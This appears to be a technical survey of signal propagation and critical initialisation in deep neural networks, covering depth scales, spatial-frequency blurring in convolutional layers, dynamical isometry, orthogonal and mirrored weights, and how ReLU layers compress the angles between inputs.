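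A convolutional layer therefore changes the covariances in two steps. The activation function transforms each one separately, and the kernel then averages the results over neighbouring positions. A fully connected layer applies only the transformation, and its covariances are between two inputs instead of two pixels. The covariance between a pixel of one image and a pixel of another follows the same kind of recursion.

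### Order, chaos and the critical line

With an activation function such as tanh, repeated layers drive every variance to a fixed value $q^*$ and the cosine similarity between any two positions to a fixed value $\rho^*$. Averaging over the kernel does not change this state, because it averages values that are already equal. A convolutional network therefore has the same fixed points as a fully connected one.

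Whether $\rho^*$ equals one depends on what a layer does to two nearly identical signals. It multiplies the small gap $1-\rho$ between them by

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The same number is the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian $DW$, because $W$ contributes a factor of $\sigma_w^2$ and $D$ contributes the mean squared slope.

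If $\chi_1<1$, the network is in the ordered phase. Gaps close with depth until all pixels hold the same value in each channel, and different images produce the same activations. If $\chi_1>1$, it is in the chaotic phase, where small gaps widen until every pair of signals has the same similarity $\rho^*<1$. In either phase, a deep enough network loses all information about how similar its inputs were. Critical initialisation sets $\chi_1=1$, the boundary between the phases. *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs* (2026) still uses this rule as the starting point for networks, including convolutional ones, in which most activations are zero.

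For ReLU, the slope is one half of the time and zero otherwise, so $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$ and the critical value is He's $\sigma_w^2=2$. For the hyperbolic tangent, the critical choices form a line in the plane of the two variances. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes the line in terms of the signal's variance:

$$\sigma_w^2=\frac1{\mathbb E[\phi'^2]},\qquad \sigma_b^2=q^*-\frac{\mathbb E[\phi^2]}{\mathbb E[\phi'^2]},$$

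with both averages over a Gaussian of variance $q^*$. The line starts at $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, where the signal is so small that the hyperbolic tangent is effectively linear. Further along it passes through $\sigma_w^2=1.95$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.09$. (A finite width $N$ moves the line for a typical network, by about $8/N$ in $\sigma_w^2$ at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$.)

Away from the line, the deviation from the fixed point shrinks as $e^{-l/\xi}$, with the depth scale

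$$\xi=-\frac1{\log\chi}.$$

In the ordered phase, $\chi$ equals $\chi_1$. In the chaotic phase, $\chi$ equals $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(h_1)\phi'(h_2)]$ for two signals with similarity $\rho^*$, and $\chi$ is below one even though $\chi_1$ is above one. The depth scale is 9.5 layers for $\chi=0.9$ and 99.5 layers for $\chi=0.99$, and it grows without bound as $\chi$ approaches one.

During backpropagation, each layer also multiplies the expected squared gradient by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. This calculation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, but they are the same weights, so the prediction needs testing. Xiao and colleagues tested it in a random convolutional network with 100 layers and 2,000 channels, using $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2$ from 1.0 to 4.25. The squared gradients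 decayed or grew exponentially at very nearly the predicted rates.

### A depth scale for every spatial frequency

So far the averaging over the kernel has made no difference, because it does not affect the fixed point. It does affect how signals approach the fixed point. Consider all pairs of positions a distance $d$ apart, with $d\neq0$, and let $g^l(p)$ be the deviation of $\Sigma^l(p,p+d)$ from its fixed value. For small deviations the recursion becomes

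$$g^{l+1}(p)=\chi\sum_s v_s\,g^l(p+s).$$

With a uniform three-wide kernel, each layer replaces every deviation with $\chi$ times the mean of that deviation and its two neighbours, so a deep network blurs the deviations repeatedly.

Blurring leaves a constant pattern unchanged and flattens a rapidly varying one. If $g$ is a wave that completes $f$ cycles across the image, the layer multiplies it by $\chi\lambda_f$, where

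$$\lambda_f=\sum_s v_s\,e^{2\pi ifs/n}=\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi f/n)}3$$

for the uniform three-wide kernel. Every frequency therefore has its own depth scale, $\xi_f=-1/\log(\chi|\lambda_f|)$. (The variances, at $d=0$, obey the same equation with a different constant in place of $\chi$, usually a smaller one.)

With eight positions, each layer at criticality multiplies the slowest wave by $\lambda_1=(1+2\cos45^\circ)/3\approx0.805$, so about 1.3% of it remains after 20 layers. The table compares the uniform kernel with two others at $\chi=1$. Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 have the same values as 3, 2 and 1, respectively.

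| Cycles across the image | $\lambda_f$, uniform kernel | Depth scale, uniform kernel | Left after 20 layers, uniform | Left after 20 layers, 95% of variance at centre | Left after 20 layers, all at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.805 | 4.6 layers | 1.3% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.9 layers | below 0.0000001% | 36% | 100% |
| 3 | −0.138 | 0.5 layers | below 0.0000001% | 17% | 100% |
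| 4 | −0.333 | 0.9 layers | below 0.0000001% | 12% | 100% |

In a deep critical network with uniform kernels, only the constant patterns remain. They contain the average similarity between pixels a given distance apart, but not how that similarity varies across the image. Information about location lasts through more layers in larger images, because the depth scale of the slowest-decaying wave grows roughly as the square of the image width. This depth scale is about 78 layers for a width of 32 positions and 3,800 for 224. Finer patterns still disappear much sooner.

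At criticality, all the depth scales are infinite if all the weight variance is at the kernel's centre, as it is in delta-orthogonal kernels. The sum for $\lambda_f$ then has only one term, and $\lambda_f=1$ for every frequency. In general, $\lambda_f$ is a weighted average of complex numbers of modulus one, so its modulus is one only if those numbers are equal wherever $v_s$ is nonzero. If two neighbouring kernel positions both have nonzero variance, this happens only at frequency zero.

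An orthogonal kernel can still cause this blurring. One built from projections moves parts of each pixel's vector to neighbouring pixels, and over many layers this spreads the norm more evenly across positions.

Xiao and colleagues checked the separate depth scales by simulating many random networks on images of ten positions. Their kernels had 95% of the variance at the centre and 2.5% on each side, so that the higher frequencies would fade slowly enough to measure. They started the covariances slightly away from the fixed point and followed each frequency through the layers. The decay rates agreed closely with the theory.

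### How deep a network can be and still train

If a signal decays too far before it reaches the last layer, it carries little information that training can use, so $\xi$ should limit how deep a trainable network can be. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers, using MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Networks trained if their depth was below about $6\xi$, on both data sets and with two training algorithms. At a depth of $6\xi$, only $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of the initial deviation remains.

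Xiao and colleagues then trained many convolutional networks on MNIST, with depths from 10 to 600 layers and $\sigma_w^2$ from 0 to 4. They kept the bias variance at $2\times10^{-5}$, which puts the critical $\sigma_w^2$ at about 1.05. Heat maps of training accuracy after 500, 2,500, 10,000 and 100,000 steps show a trainable region that narrows towards the critical value as depth increases. The curve $6\xi$ follows the edge of this region well. The limit is strict in the ordered phase, where the theory gives $6\xi\approx57$ layers at $\sigma_w^2=0.9$ and about 460 at $\sigma_w^2=0.99$.

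The heat map supports the shape of the predicted boundary more than its exact position. The factor of six came from the earlier experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it. The curve also uses the depth scale of frequency zero, which is the longest. Networks far deeper than the other depth scales still fitted the MNIST training images, so constant patterns must have been enough to fit them.

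In the ordered phase, gradients vanish at the same rate as differences between inputs, so either could be the reason training fails. Another experiment helps to separate the two by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Near criticality, dropout leaves the average size of the gradients stable, but two copies of the same image with different activations removed become less similar from layer to layer. Perfect similarity is therefore no longer a fixed point, and $\xi$ is finite for every choice of variances. In Schoenholz and colleagues' fully connected networks on MNIST, removing 1% of the activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The trainable region followed $\xi$ rather than the depth scale of the gradients, which suggests that a loss of information can prevent training even when gradients are the right size.

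Xiao and colleagues trained critical networks of up to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10, using orthogonal kernels with weight spread over all nine positions. Every network that finished training reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy fell steadily with depth, and the deepest network did only marginally better than a fully connected one.

To find out whether blurring was responsible, they compared five variance profiles, GS0 to GS4, on the same task. GS0 puts all the variance at the kernel's centre, GS4 spreads it uniformly, and the other three lie in between. All five use independent Gaussian weights at criticality, so neither $\chi_1$ nor orthogonality can explain a difference between them. The layers work on 8 by 8 grids, which have 64 spatial frequencies, and under GS4 a layer keeps more than half of the signal at only nine of them.

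From a depth of about 35 layers, test accuracy dropped faster with depth the more evenly a profile spread its variance, as the theory predicts. With the uniform profile, accuracy was already below 70% at 259 layers. This fits the blurring explanation well, though GS0 networks also start without any mixing between neighbouring pixels, which could itself affect how well they generalise. The small grid also exaggerates the effect, since blurring takes longer to flatten a larger grid.

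### Why criticality is not sufficient

In a plain network without normalisation layers or skip connections, criticality is necessary at great depth, because any value of $\chi_1$ other than 1 makes gradients vanish or explode exponentially. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, point out that a network which trains easily need not perform well afterwards, and the five variance profiles are an example. Criticality fixes the mean of the Jacobian's squared singular values but not their spread, which is wide for independent Gaussian weights. Even the mean is less certain before the signal reaches the fixed point, because $\chi_1$ describes a layer only at that point.

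In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille study the point where the critical line begins. For the hyperbolic tangent this is $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$. Since $\tanh z\approx z-z^3/3$, a small signal of variance $q_l$ obeys

$$q_{l+1}\approx q_l-2q_l^2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad q_l\approx\frac1{2l}.$$

The mean squared slope at layer $l$ is then about $1-2q_l=1-1/l$, so its product over $L$ layers falls as $1/L$. After 100 layers, the mean squared singular value of the whole Jacobian is on the order of 1%. Combette and colleagues prove the same decay for a class of smooth, bounded activation functions that includes the sine.

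The decay also occurs with orthogonal weights, although they keep the singular values closer together. With orthogonal weights, the standard deviation of the squared singular values falls as $1/L$, at the same rate as their mean, whereas with Gaussian weights it falls only as $1/\sqrt L$ and so grows relative to the mean. Measurements on a sine network with 256 layers of 256 neurons matched both rates. Power-law decay is still much slower than the exponential decay of the ordered phase. Doshi and colleagues had earlier shown that along the whole critical line the mean either settles at a constant or changes as a power of depth.

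With a small bias variance, the signal's variance settles at a nonzero value instead of decaying to zero. For the bias variance used in the MNIST heat map, $2\times10^{-5}$, the critical network has $q^*\approx0.025$. The signal reaches this level within a few tens of layers, and after that each layer's mean squared singular value is almost exactly one.

The cost is that inputs slowly become more alike. Caesar gives the gap between two inputs on the critical line, after the signal has settled, as

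$$1-\rho_l=\frac{1-\rho_0}{1+\kappa\,(1-\rho_0)\,l},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the curvature of the activation function and is about $2q^{*2}$ for the hyperbolic tangent at small $q^*$. At great depth the gap approaches $1/(\kappa l)$ whatever its initial size, so pairs of inputs that began with different similarities end up with nearly the same one. For $q^*\approx0.025$, $\kappa$ is about 0.001, and 1,000 layers reduce a gap of 0.5 to about 0.33. Further along the line, at $q^*=0.14$ and $\sigma_w^2\approx1.24$, $\kappa$ is about 0.02 and the same depth reduces it to 0.05.

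This compression almost disappears at the starting point of the line, where $q_l\approx1/(2l)$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/(2l^2)$ and its sum over layers stays finite at any depth. Combette and colleagues confirm that, for inputs of moderate norm, the similarity at infinite depth stays close to its original value. With the hyperbolic tangent, a designer therefore has to choose between gradients that shrink slowly and similarities that converge slowly, and a very small bias variance keeps both effects weak over hundreds of layers.

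The shrinking Jacobian need not prevent learning. Combette and colleagues examine the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output for another. Layer $l$ contributes the covariance of its activations, which is proportional to $1/l$, multiplied by the squared Jacobian from that layer to the output, which is proportional to $l/L$. Early layers have weaker gradients but stronger activations, and these effects cancel, so every layer contributes about $1/L$. The sum over $L$ layers therefore stays finite and is proportional to the final similarity of the two examples.

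This derivation is for fully connected networks whose width goes to infinity before their depth, and convolutional networks are left to future work. But in a wide convolutional network, the variance follows the same recursion once averaging has evened it out across positions, so the Jacobian should decay in the same way.

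## Activation functions and the singular values of the whole network

At criticality, the mean squared singular value of a wide network's Jacobian is one, whatever the activation function. The spread of the singular values depends on both the weights and the activation function. The Jacobian is the product $J=D^LW^L\cdots D^1W^1$, and orthogonal kernels can make every $W^l$ an isometry up to a constant factor. Any spread then comes from the matrices $D^l$, which hold the slopes of the activation function.

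Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculated the combined effect for wide, fully connected networks at criticality. Let

$$\mu_k=\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^{2k}\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

so that $\mu_1$ is the mean squared slope and $\mu_2$ the mean fourth power of the slope. The squared singular values of $J$ then have variance

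$$\sigma_{JJ^T}^2=L\left(\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1^2}-1-s_1\right).$$

The term $\mu_2/\mu_1^2-1$ is the variance of the squared slopes after rescaling them to mean one. The term $-s_1$ is the same variance for the squared singular values of the weight matrix. It is 0 for orthogonal weights and 1 for Gaussian weights. Each layer adds both terms to the total.

The variances add because of a result from free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose directions are unrelated to one another. If the squared singular values of two such matrices have mean one and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, those of the product have variance $v_1+v_2$. If both matrices stretched the same directions by independent factors, the variance would be $(1+v_1)(1+v_2)-1$ instead. For 100 ReLU layers with orthogonal weights, the first formula gives a variance of 100 and the second gives about $10^{30}$. The slopes in a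 network depend on its weights, so the theory does not obviously apply, but *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (2019) provides a rigorous foundation for using it here.

The formula also covers convolutional networks with delta-orthogonal kernels, because such a network applies the same fully connected network to each pixel separately, with the number of channels as its width. At 100 layers, the formula gives the following variances.

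| Activation function | $\mu_2/\mu_1^2$ | Variance, orthogonal weights | Variance, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| ReLU | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, $q^*=0.82$ ($\sigma_w^2=2$) | 1.49 | 49 | 149 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, $q^*=0.025$ ($\sigma_w^2=1.05$) | 1.004 | 0.4 | 100.4 |

Neither term can be negative, so a good activation function cannot cancel the spread in singular values caused by Gaussian weights, and orthogonal weights cannot cancel the spread caused by ReLU. The largest singular value of a 100-layer orthogonal ReLU network is 16.4 according to Pennington and colleagues' 2017 formulas, almost the same as the 16.5 of a linear network with Gaussian weights.

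### How small the activations must be

A ReLU has slope zero for half of its inputs, so each layer deletes about half of all directions at any given input. The critical weight variance doubles the squared length of what remains. Scaling the signal down does not change the slopes, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$.

The hyperbolic tangent is different because it is nearly linear around zero. Its squared slope is approximately $1-2z^2$ for small $z$. If $z$ has variance $q^*$, the variance of this expression is $8q^{*2}$, so an orthogonal network of depth $L$ has

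$$\sigma_{JJ^T}^2\approx8\,q^{*2}L.$$

Keeping the variance at a chosen value $\sigma_0^2$ requires $q^*\approx\sigma_0/\sqrt{8L}$, so the typical size of an activation, $\sqrt{q^*}$, must shrink as $L^{-1/4}$. Pennington and colleagues write that $q^*$ should vary inversely with $L$, but their formula for the error function, which has a similar shape, also gives $q^*\propto 1/\sqrt L$.

The requirement is easier to meet for the hard hyperbolic tangent, which equals $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ and is constant outside that range. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons operate in the linear range, the variance with orthogonal weights is $L(1-p)/p$. Pennington and colleagues (2017) suggest $p\approx1-1/L$, which keeps the variance at about one. Because Gaussian tails fall off so quickly, a small reduction in $q^*$ offsets a large increase in depth. The next table shows the values needed for a stricter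 target, $\sigma_0^2=0.01$.

| Depth | $q^*$, hyperbolic tangent | Bias variance, hyperbolic tangent | $q^*$, hard hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0035 | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.00035 | $6\times10^{-11}$ | 0.042 |

The bias variances follow from the critical line, on which $\sigma_b^2\approx\tfrac43q^{*3}$ when $q^*$ is small. The input has to be equally small, because otherwise the signal takes on the order of $1/(2q^*)$ layers to shrink to its final level (about 140 layers for $q^*=0.0035$), and the early layers add more spread than the formula predicts.

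### Equal variances, different smallest singular values

The variance alone does not determine whether every singular value is close to one. Pennington and colleagues found that if $q^*$ falls with depth so that the variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$, the whole distribution of singular values approaches a limit. Activation functions with quite different graphs can share the same limit, which is called universality. Many common functions have one of two limits. The first applies when every slope is either zero or one, as in the hard hyperbolic tangent, and the second when the slopes vary smoothly around one, as in the error function and the ordinary hyperbolic tangent.

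For $\sigma_0^2=0.25$, all the singular values lie between 0.57 and 1.56 in the smooth limit. In the zero-or-one limit, three quarters of them equal 1.13 and the rest lie between 0 and 0.82. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed closely with both limits.

The contrast is sharper at $\sigma_0^2=0.01$, where the singular values in the smooth limit range from 0.90 to 1.10. In the zero-or-one limit, 99% of them are 1.005, but the remaining 1% are below 0.17. The hard hyperbolic tangent allows larger activations at a given variance, but it nearly erases a few directions. Only the smooth network is isometric under a strict definition that requires all singular values to be close to one.

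Pennington and colleagues also proved that, for any activation function with slope one at the origin, random weights must be orthogonal to lead to a stable limit. Any spread in the singular values of the weights keeps growing with depth.

### Training speed at 200 layers

Pennington and colleagues tested in 2017 whether the spread of the singular values affects training. They trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, using both orthogonal and Gaussian initial weights for each of three critical settings, which were the hyperbolic tangent with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ and with $\sigma_w^2=2$, and ReLU. They chose the best learning rate for each case, averaged the results over 30 networks, and repeated the comparison with four training algorithms.

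The formula predicts a large benefit from orthogonal weights only in the first setting, where the variance at this depth is 0.8 with orthogonal weights and 201 with Gaussian weights. The corresponding variances are 97 and 297 for the larger tanh activations, and 200 and 400 for ReLU. As predicted, orthogonal and Gaussian weights gave clearly different learning curves in the first setting and similar ones in the other two. With every training algorithm, the most isometric network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the least isometric ReLU network.

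The comparison between tanh and ReLU is hard to interpret because the two functions also differ in how quickly they make inputs alike. The comparison between orthogonal and Gaussian weights in the first setting is easier to interpret because, in wide networks, both kinds of weights change the similarity of two inputs in the same way. Changes in similarity therefore cannot explain the difference in speed.

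Even the isometric networks took longer to train as they became deeper. With $q^*=0.025$, the number of steps needed to reach 25% accuracy grew as $\sqrt L$, whereas Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had found no dependence on depth for orthogonal linear networks. At a fixed depth of 200, a smaller $q^*$ allowed a larger learning rate and so faster training.

### Isometry and near-linearity

The activation functions that do well in these calculations are almost linear over the range the network uses. Qi and colleagues trace this to the Mazur–Ulam theorem, which states that any distance-preserving map from one real normed space onto another must be linear, apart from a constant shift.

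Suppose that $f$ preserves distances in Euclidean space, and let $m$ be the midpoint of $x$ and $y$. Then $f(m)$ is at distance $\|x-y\|/2$ from both $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, which are $\|x-y\|$ apart. The midpoint of $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ is the only point with this property, so $f$ sends midpoints to midpoints. Any continuous map that does this is linear up to a shift.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a network with any nonlinearity cannot be an isometry. This is correct for distances between arbitrary pairs of inputs, but dynamical isometry only concerns derivatives. If a smooth network has as many outputs as inputs and its Jacobian is exactly orthogonal everywhere, the network must still be linear up to a shift. This linearity no longer follows if the activation function has kinks or the network has more outputs than inputs.

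For the hyperbolic tangent, the link between isometry and linearity can be measured. When $q^*$ is small, the nonlinear part of a wide layer's output accounts for about $\tfrac23q^{*2}$ of its variance, one twelfth of the $8q^{*2}$ that the layer adds to the variance of the squared singular values. Both quantities add up over the layers, so reducing one reduces the other in proportion. At $q^*=0.025$, the nonlinear part is roughly 4% of the output variance after 100 layers. In a network that meets the stricter target of $\sigma_0^2=0.01$, it is less than 0.1%.

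This is the basis of the objection that isometric networks are pseudo-linear. Depth does not increase the range of functions a linear network can represent. Murray and colleagues warn that if training settles in a local minimum close to the starting point, the network may continue to act as a linear map. *Transforming Rank* describes a trade-off in plain networks, where a nonlinearity that makes the network expressive also reduces the rank of its Jacobian.

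Murray and colleagues nevertheless recommend activation functions that are exactly linear on an interval from $-a$ to $a$ and bounded outside it. They prove that if $\sigma_b^2/a^2$ approaches zero, $\mu_2/\mu_1^2$ approaches one and a layer's effect on the similarity of two inputs disappears. For inputs with non-negative similarity, one layer changes the similarity by less than

$$\left(\frac8\pi\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{a^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

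At $\sigma_b^2/a^2=0.001$, the guarantee allows a change of 0.14 per layer, which is too loose to be useful for a network of 100 layers. In the paper's experiments, though, modest increases in $a$ captured many of the benefits, and the shape of the activation function outside the linear interval had little effect on training.

The objection still applies if the linear interval is widened. If $\phi_a(z)=a\,\phi_1(z/a)$, a network that uses $\phi_a$ computes the same function as one that uses $\phi_1$, with inputs and biases divided by $a$ and the output multiplied by $a$. Only the size of the signal relative to the linear interval matters at initialisation, so a wider interval makes the network more linear, just as a smaller signal does. However, a wider interval keeps the signal at a convenient size and permits larger biases.

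A network that starts nearly linear need not stay that way, because training can enlarge the weights and push neurons out of their linear range. Some nonlinearity at the start still seems to help. In Pennington and colleagues' experiments with orthogonal tanh networks, learning speed and test accuracy were both best at a small positive $q^*$ rather than at the smallest value, where the initial Jacobian is closest to an isometry. The same $q^*$ also best preserved isometry in the later stages of training.

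### Moving the kink of the ReLU

One compromise is the shifted ReLU, $\max(z,b)$, whose kink is at a negative threshold $b$. It equals the ordinary ReLU at $b=0$ and approaches the identity as $b$ goes to minus infinity. If its inputs are Gaussian with variance one and the threshold is $-1$, the slope is one for 84% of them. With orthogonal weights at the critical scale, each layer then adds 0.19 to the variance of the squared singular values, compared with 1 for the ordinary ReLU. A threshold of $-2$ reduces this to 0.023.

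Qi and colleagues tested the shifted ReLU on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 34-layer convolutional networks without normalisation layers or skip connections. All but the first network in the table below used the delta kernel at initialisation and a penalty that kept the kernels nearly orthogonal during training.

| Activation function | Kernels | Accuracy |
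|---|---|---|
| ReLU | He's initialisation, no penalty | 63.09% |
| ReLU | Delta kernel and penalty | 46.83% |
| Shifted ReLU, threshold fixed at −1 | Delta kernel and penalty | 70.27% |
| Shifted ReLU, threshold learned from −1 | Delta kernel and penalty | 70.45% |
| Shifted ReLU, threshold learned from −2 | Delta kernel and penalty | 70.04% |

Isometric kernels made the ReLU network worse. Qi and colleagues explain that an orthogonal convolution does not make up for what ReLU removes, so the signal may shrink exponentially with depth. He initialisation includes a factor of two in the weight variance to prevent this. The delta kernel may also block some gradients. Where a layer has more output channels than input channels, this kernel leaves the extra channels at exactly zero. Standard software treats the slope of ReLU as zero at that point, so the gradient cannot reach the weights of those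 channels. A threshold of $-1$ avoids this because the slope at zero is then one.

The learned thresholds stayed close to $-1$, so each layer remained substantially nonlinear. Starting the thresholds at $-2$, which brings the activation function closer to the identity, gave slightly lower accuracy. The penalty acted throughout training, so the comparison reflects training as well as initialisation, but it shows that orthogonal kernels need a suitable activation function.

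### Mirrored weights

Another way to obtain isometry keeps the ordinary ReLU and arranges the weights so that no information is lost. It uses the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z.$$

If one neuron holds the positive part of a number and a second holds the negative part, the next layer can recover the number by subtraction. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2019), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, build this into the initial weights of each layer by setting

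$$W=\begin{pmatrix}W_0&-W_0\\-W_0&W_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the activations arriving at the layer are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ in the first half of the neurons and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ in the second half. Multiplying by $W$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}W_0\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)\big)\\-W_0\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)\big)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}W_0h\\-W_0h\end{pmatrix}.$$

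After the next ReLU, the two halves hold the positive and negative parts of $W_0h$, so the pattern repeats and $h$ passes through the network as if there were no activation function. If $W_0$ is orthogonal, the map from one layer's $h$ to the next preserves all norms and inner products, at any depth and for every draw of $W_0$.

The drawback is that the network needs two neurons for each number in the signal. The isometry also applies only to $h$, not to arbitrary activations. The full matrix $W$ sends any vector with two equal halves to zero, but a change in $h$ never produces such a vector.

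This network is exactly linear at initialisation, so the pseudo-linearity objection applies in its strongest form. Training can remove the linearity because the entries of $W$ can all change separately. Each neuron receives a gradient only from the examples that give it a positive input, and its mirror image is inactive on those examples. The two neurons therefore receive different updates, and their weights stop mirroring each other.

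Burkholz and Dubatovka compared this scheme with He's initialisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in fully connected networks with one to ten hidden layers and 100, 300 or 500 neurons per layer. They trained 100 networks per configuration on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, for 10,000 steps each. Mirrored weights consistently gave higher test accuracy, whether $W_0$ was Gaussian or orthogonal, and orthogonal $W_0$ was the most reliable choice. Accuracy fell with depth under He's initialisation but remained stable with mirrored weights. Because the networks had at most ten hidden layers, these experiments don't show how much exact isometry helps at great depth.

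The idea came from work on convolutional networks. Burkholz and Dubatovka credit Shang and colleagues with introducing it and note that Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed it for convolutional and residual networks. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2020) gives a random initialisation of this type for convolutional networks. It preserves signals with certainty, not only on average, so it works at any width.

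In the convolutional construction, the matrix that acts on the channels at each kernel position $s$ has the same mirrored form, with its own block $K_0(s)$ in place of $W_0$. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the subtraction recovers the signal at every pixel, and the layer convolves $h$ with the smaller kernel $K_0$. If $K_0$ is orthogonal, the layer preserves the norms and inner products of whole images. A delta-orthogonal $K_0$ preserves them even with zero padding.

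### A perfect Jacobian that loses angles

Mirrored weights preserve angles because the network is linear at the start. The absolute-value network also has a perfect Jacobian, but it makes inputs more alike. A family of activation functions that Pennington and colleagues treat in their supplement includes both cases:

$$\phi(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the identity, $\alpha=0$ gives ReLU and $\alpha=1$ gives the absolute value. Values between $-1$ and $0$ give leaky ReLUs, which have a reduced but nonzero slope for negative inputs. With orthogonal weights, each layer adds

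$$\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1^2}-1=\left(\frac{1-\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\right)^2$$

to the variance of the squared singular values. A leaky ReLU needs a slope of about 0.9 on the negative side to bring the variance down to 1.1 at 100 layers.

The expression depends only on $\alpha^2$, so it is zero for both the identity and the absolute value. The absolute value, though strongly nonlinear, therefore does not reduce the rank of the Jacobian.

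The correlation function in Murray and colleagues' paper, which gives a wide layer's output similarity in terms of its input similarity, shows how much the angles between inputs shrink in return. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the values that two inputs produce at the same neuron before the activation function, scaled to variance one. In a wide layer they are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. The absolute value leaves their mean squares at one, so the output similarity is

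$$\mathbb E\big[|U_1||U_2|\big]=\frac2\pi\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho\right).$$

If the inputs are perpendicular, $\rho=0$ and the two Gaussians are independent, so the expectation is the product of two means, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\times\sqrt{2/\pi}=2/\pi\approx0.64$. One layer reduces the angle between the inputs from 90 to about 50 degrees. Repeating the calculation gives a similarity of 0.999 after 100 layers, an angle of about 2.5 degrees.

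The singular values are still exactly one because they describe how the network changes the length of paths. If two perpendicular inputs have norm one, the straight line between them has length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The network maps this line to a path of the same length, since every small step along it keeps its size. But each layer folds the path wherever a neuron's input changes sign, and after 100 layers its ends are only about 0.04 apart.

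## What a random ReLU convolution does to the angle between two images

Random ReLU layers also draw inputs together, though more slowly than absolute-value layers. In a wide fully connected layer, the output similarity depends only on the input similarity $\rho$. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call the function that links them the dual activation. For ReLU it is

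$$\hat R(\rho)=2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(U_2)\big]=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi},$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are Gaussians with variance one and correlation $\rho$. The factor of two is the one in He's weight variance.

The formula can be derived geometrically. The derivative of the expectation with respect to $\rho$ is $\mathbb E[\phi'(U_1)\phi'(U_2)]$, which for ReLU is the probability that both Gaussians are positive. If the angle between two inputs is $\theta$, a random weight vector has a positive inner product with both with probability $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. The slope of $\hat R$ is therefore $(\pi-\arccos\rho)/\pi$. Opposite inputs never activate the same neuron, so $\hat R(-1)=0$, and integrating the slope from $-1$ to $\rho$ gives $\hat R(\rho)$.

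The slope of $\hat R$ is below one for every $\rho<1$, and $\hat R(1)=1$, so $\hat R(\rho)>\rho$ for any two inputs that point in different directions. Every layer therefore reduces the angle between them. The angle between two perpendicular inputs shrinks as follows.

| Layers | Similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° |
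| 100 | 0.996 | 5° |

A larger initial angle between two images makes little difference to the final angle. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) reports that 100 layers compress similarities from $-1$ to $1$ into the interval from 0.996 to 1.

The collapse slows as the angle shrinks, because a layer reduces a small angle $\theta$ by only about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$. After $l$ layers the angle is roughly $3\pi/l$. *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the fixed-point picture of mean-field theory by proving that similarities converge to a single value for every nonlinear activation function. For ReLU at He's weight variance, $\chi_1$ is exactly one, so similarities approach that value only as a power of depth.

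This prediction assumes infinite width. Jakub and Nica (2023) calculated in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that random fluctuations in a layer of $n$ neurons typically multiply a small angle by a further factor of about $e^{-1/n}$. After 100 layers of 256 neurons, the angle is about a third smaller than the infinite-width prediction. In networks much deeper than they are wide, this factor dominates and the angle shrinks exponentially with depth.

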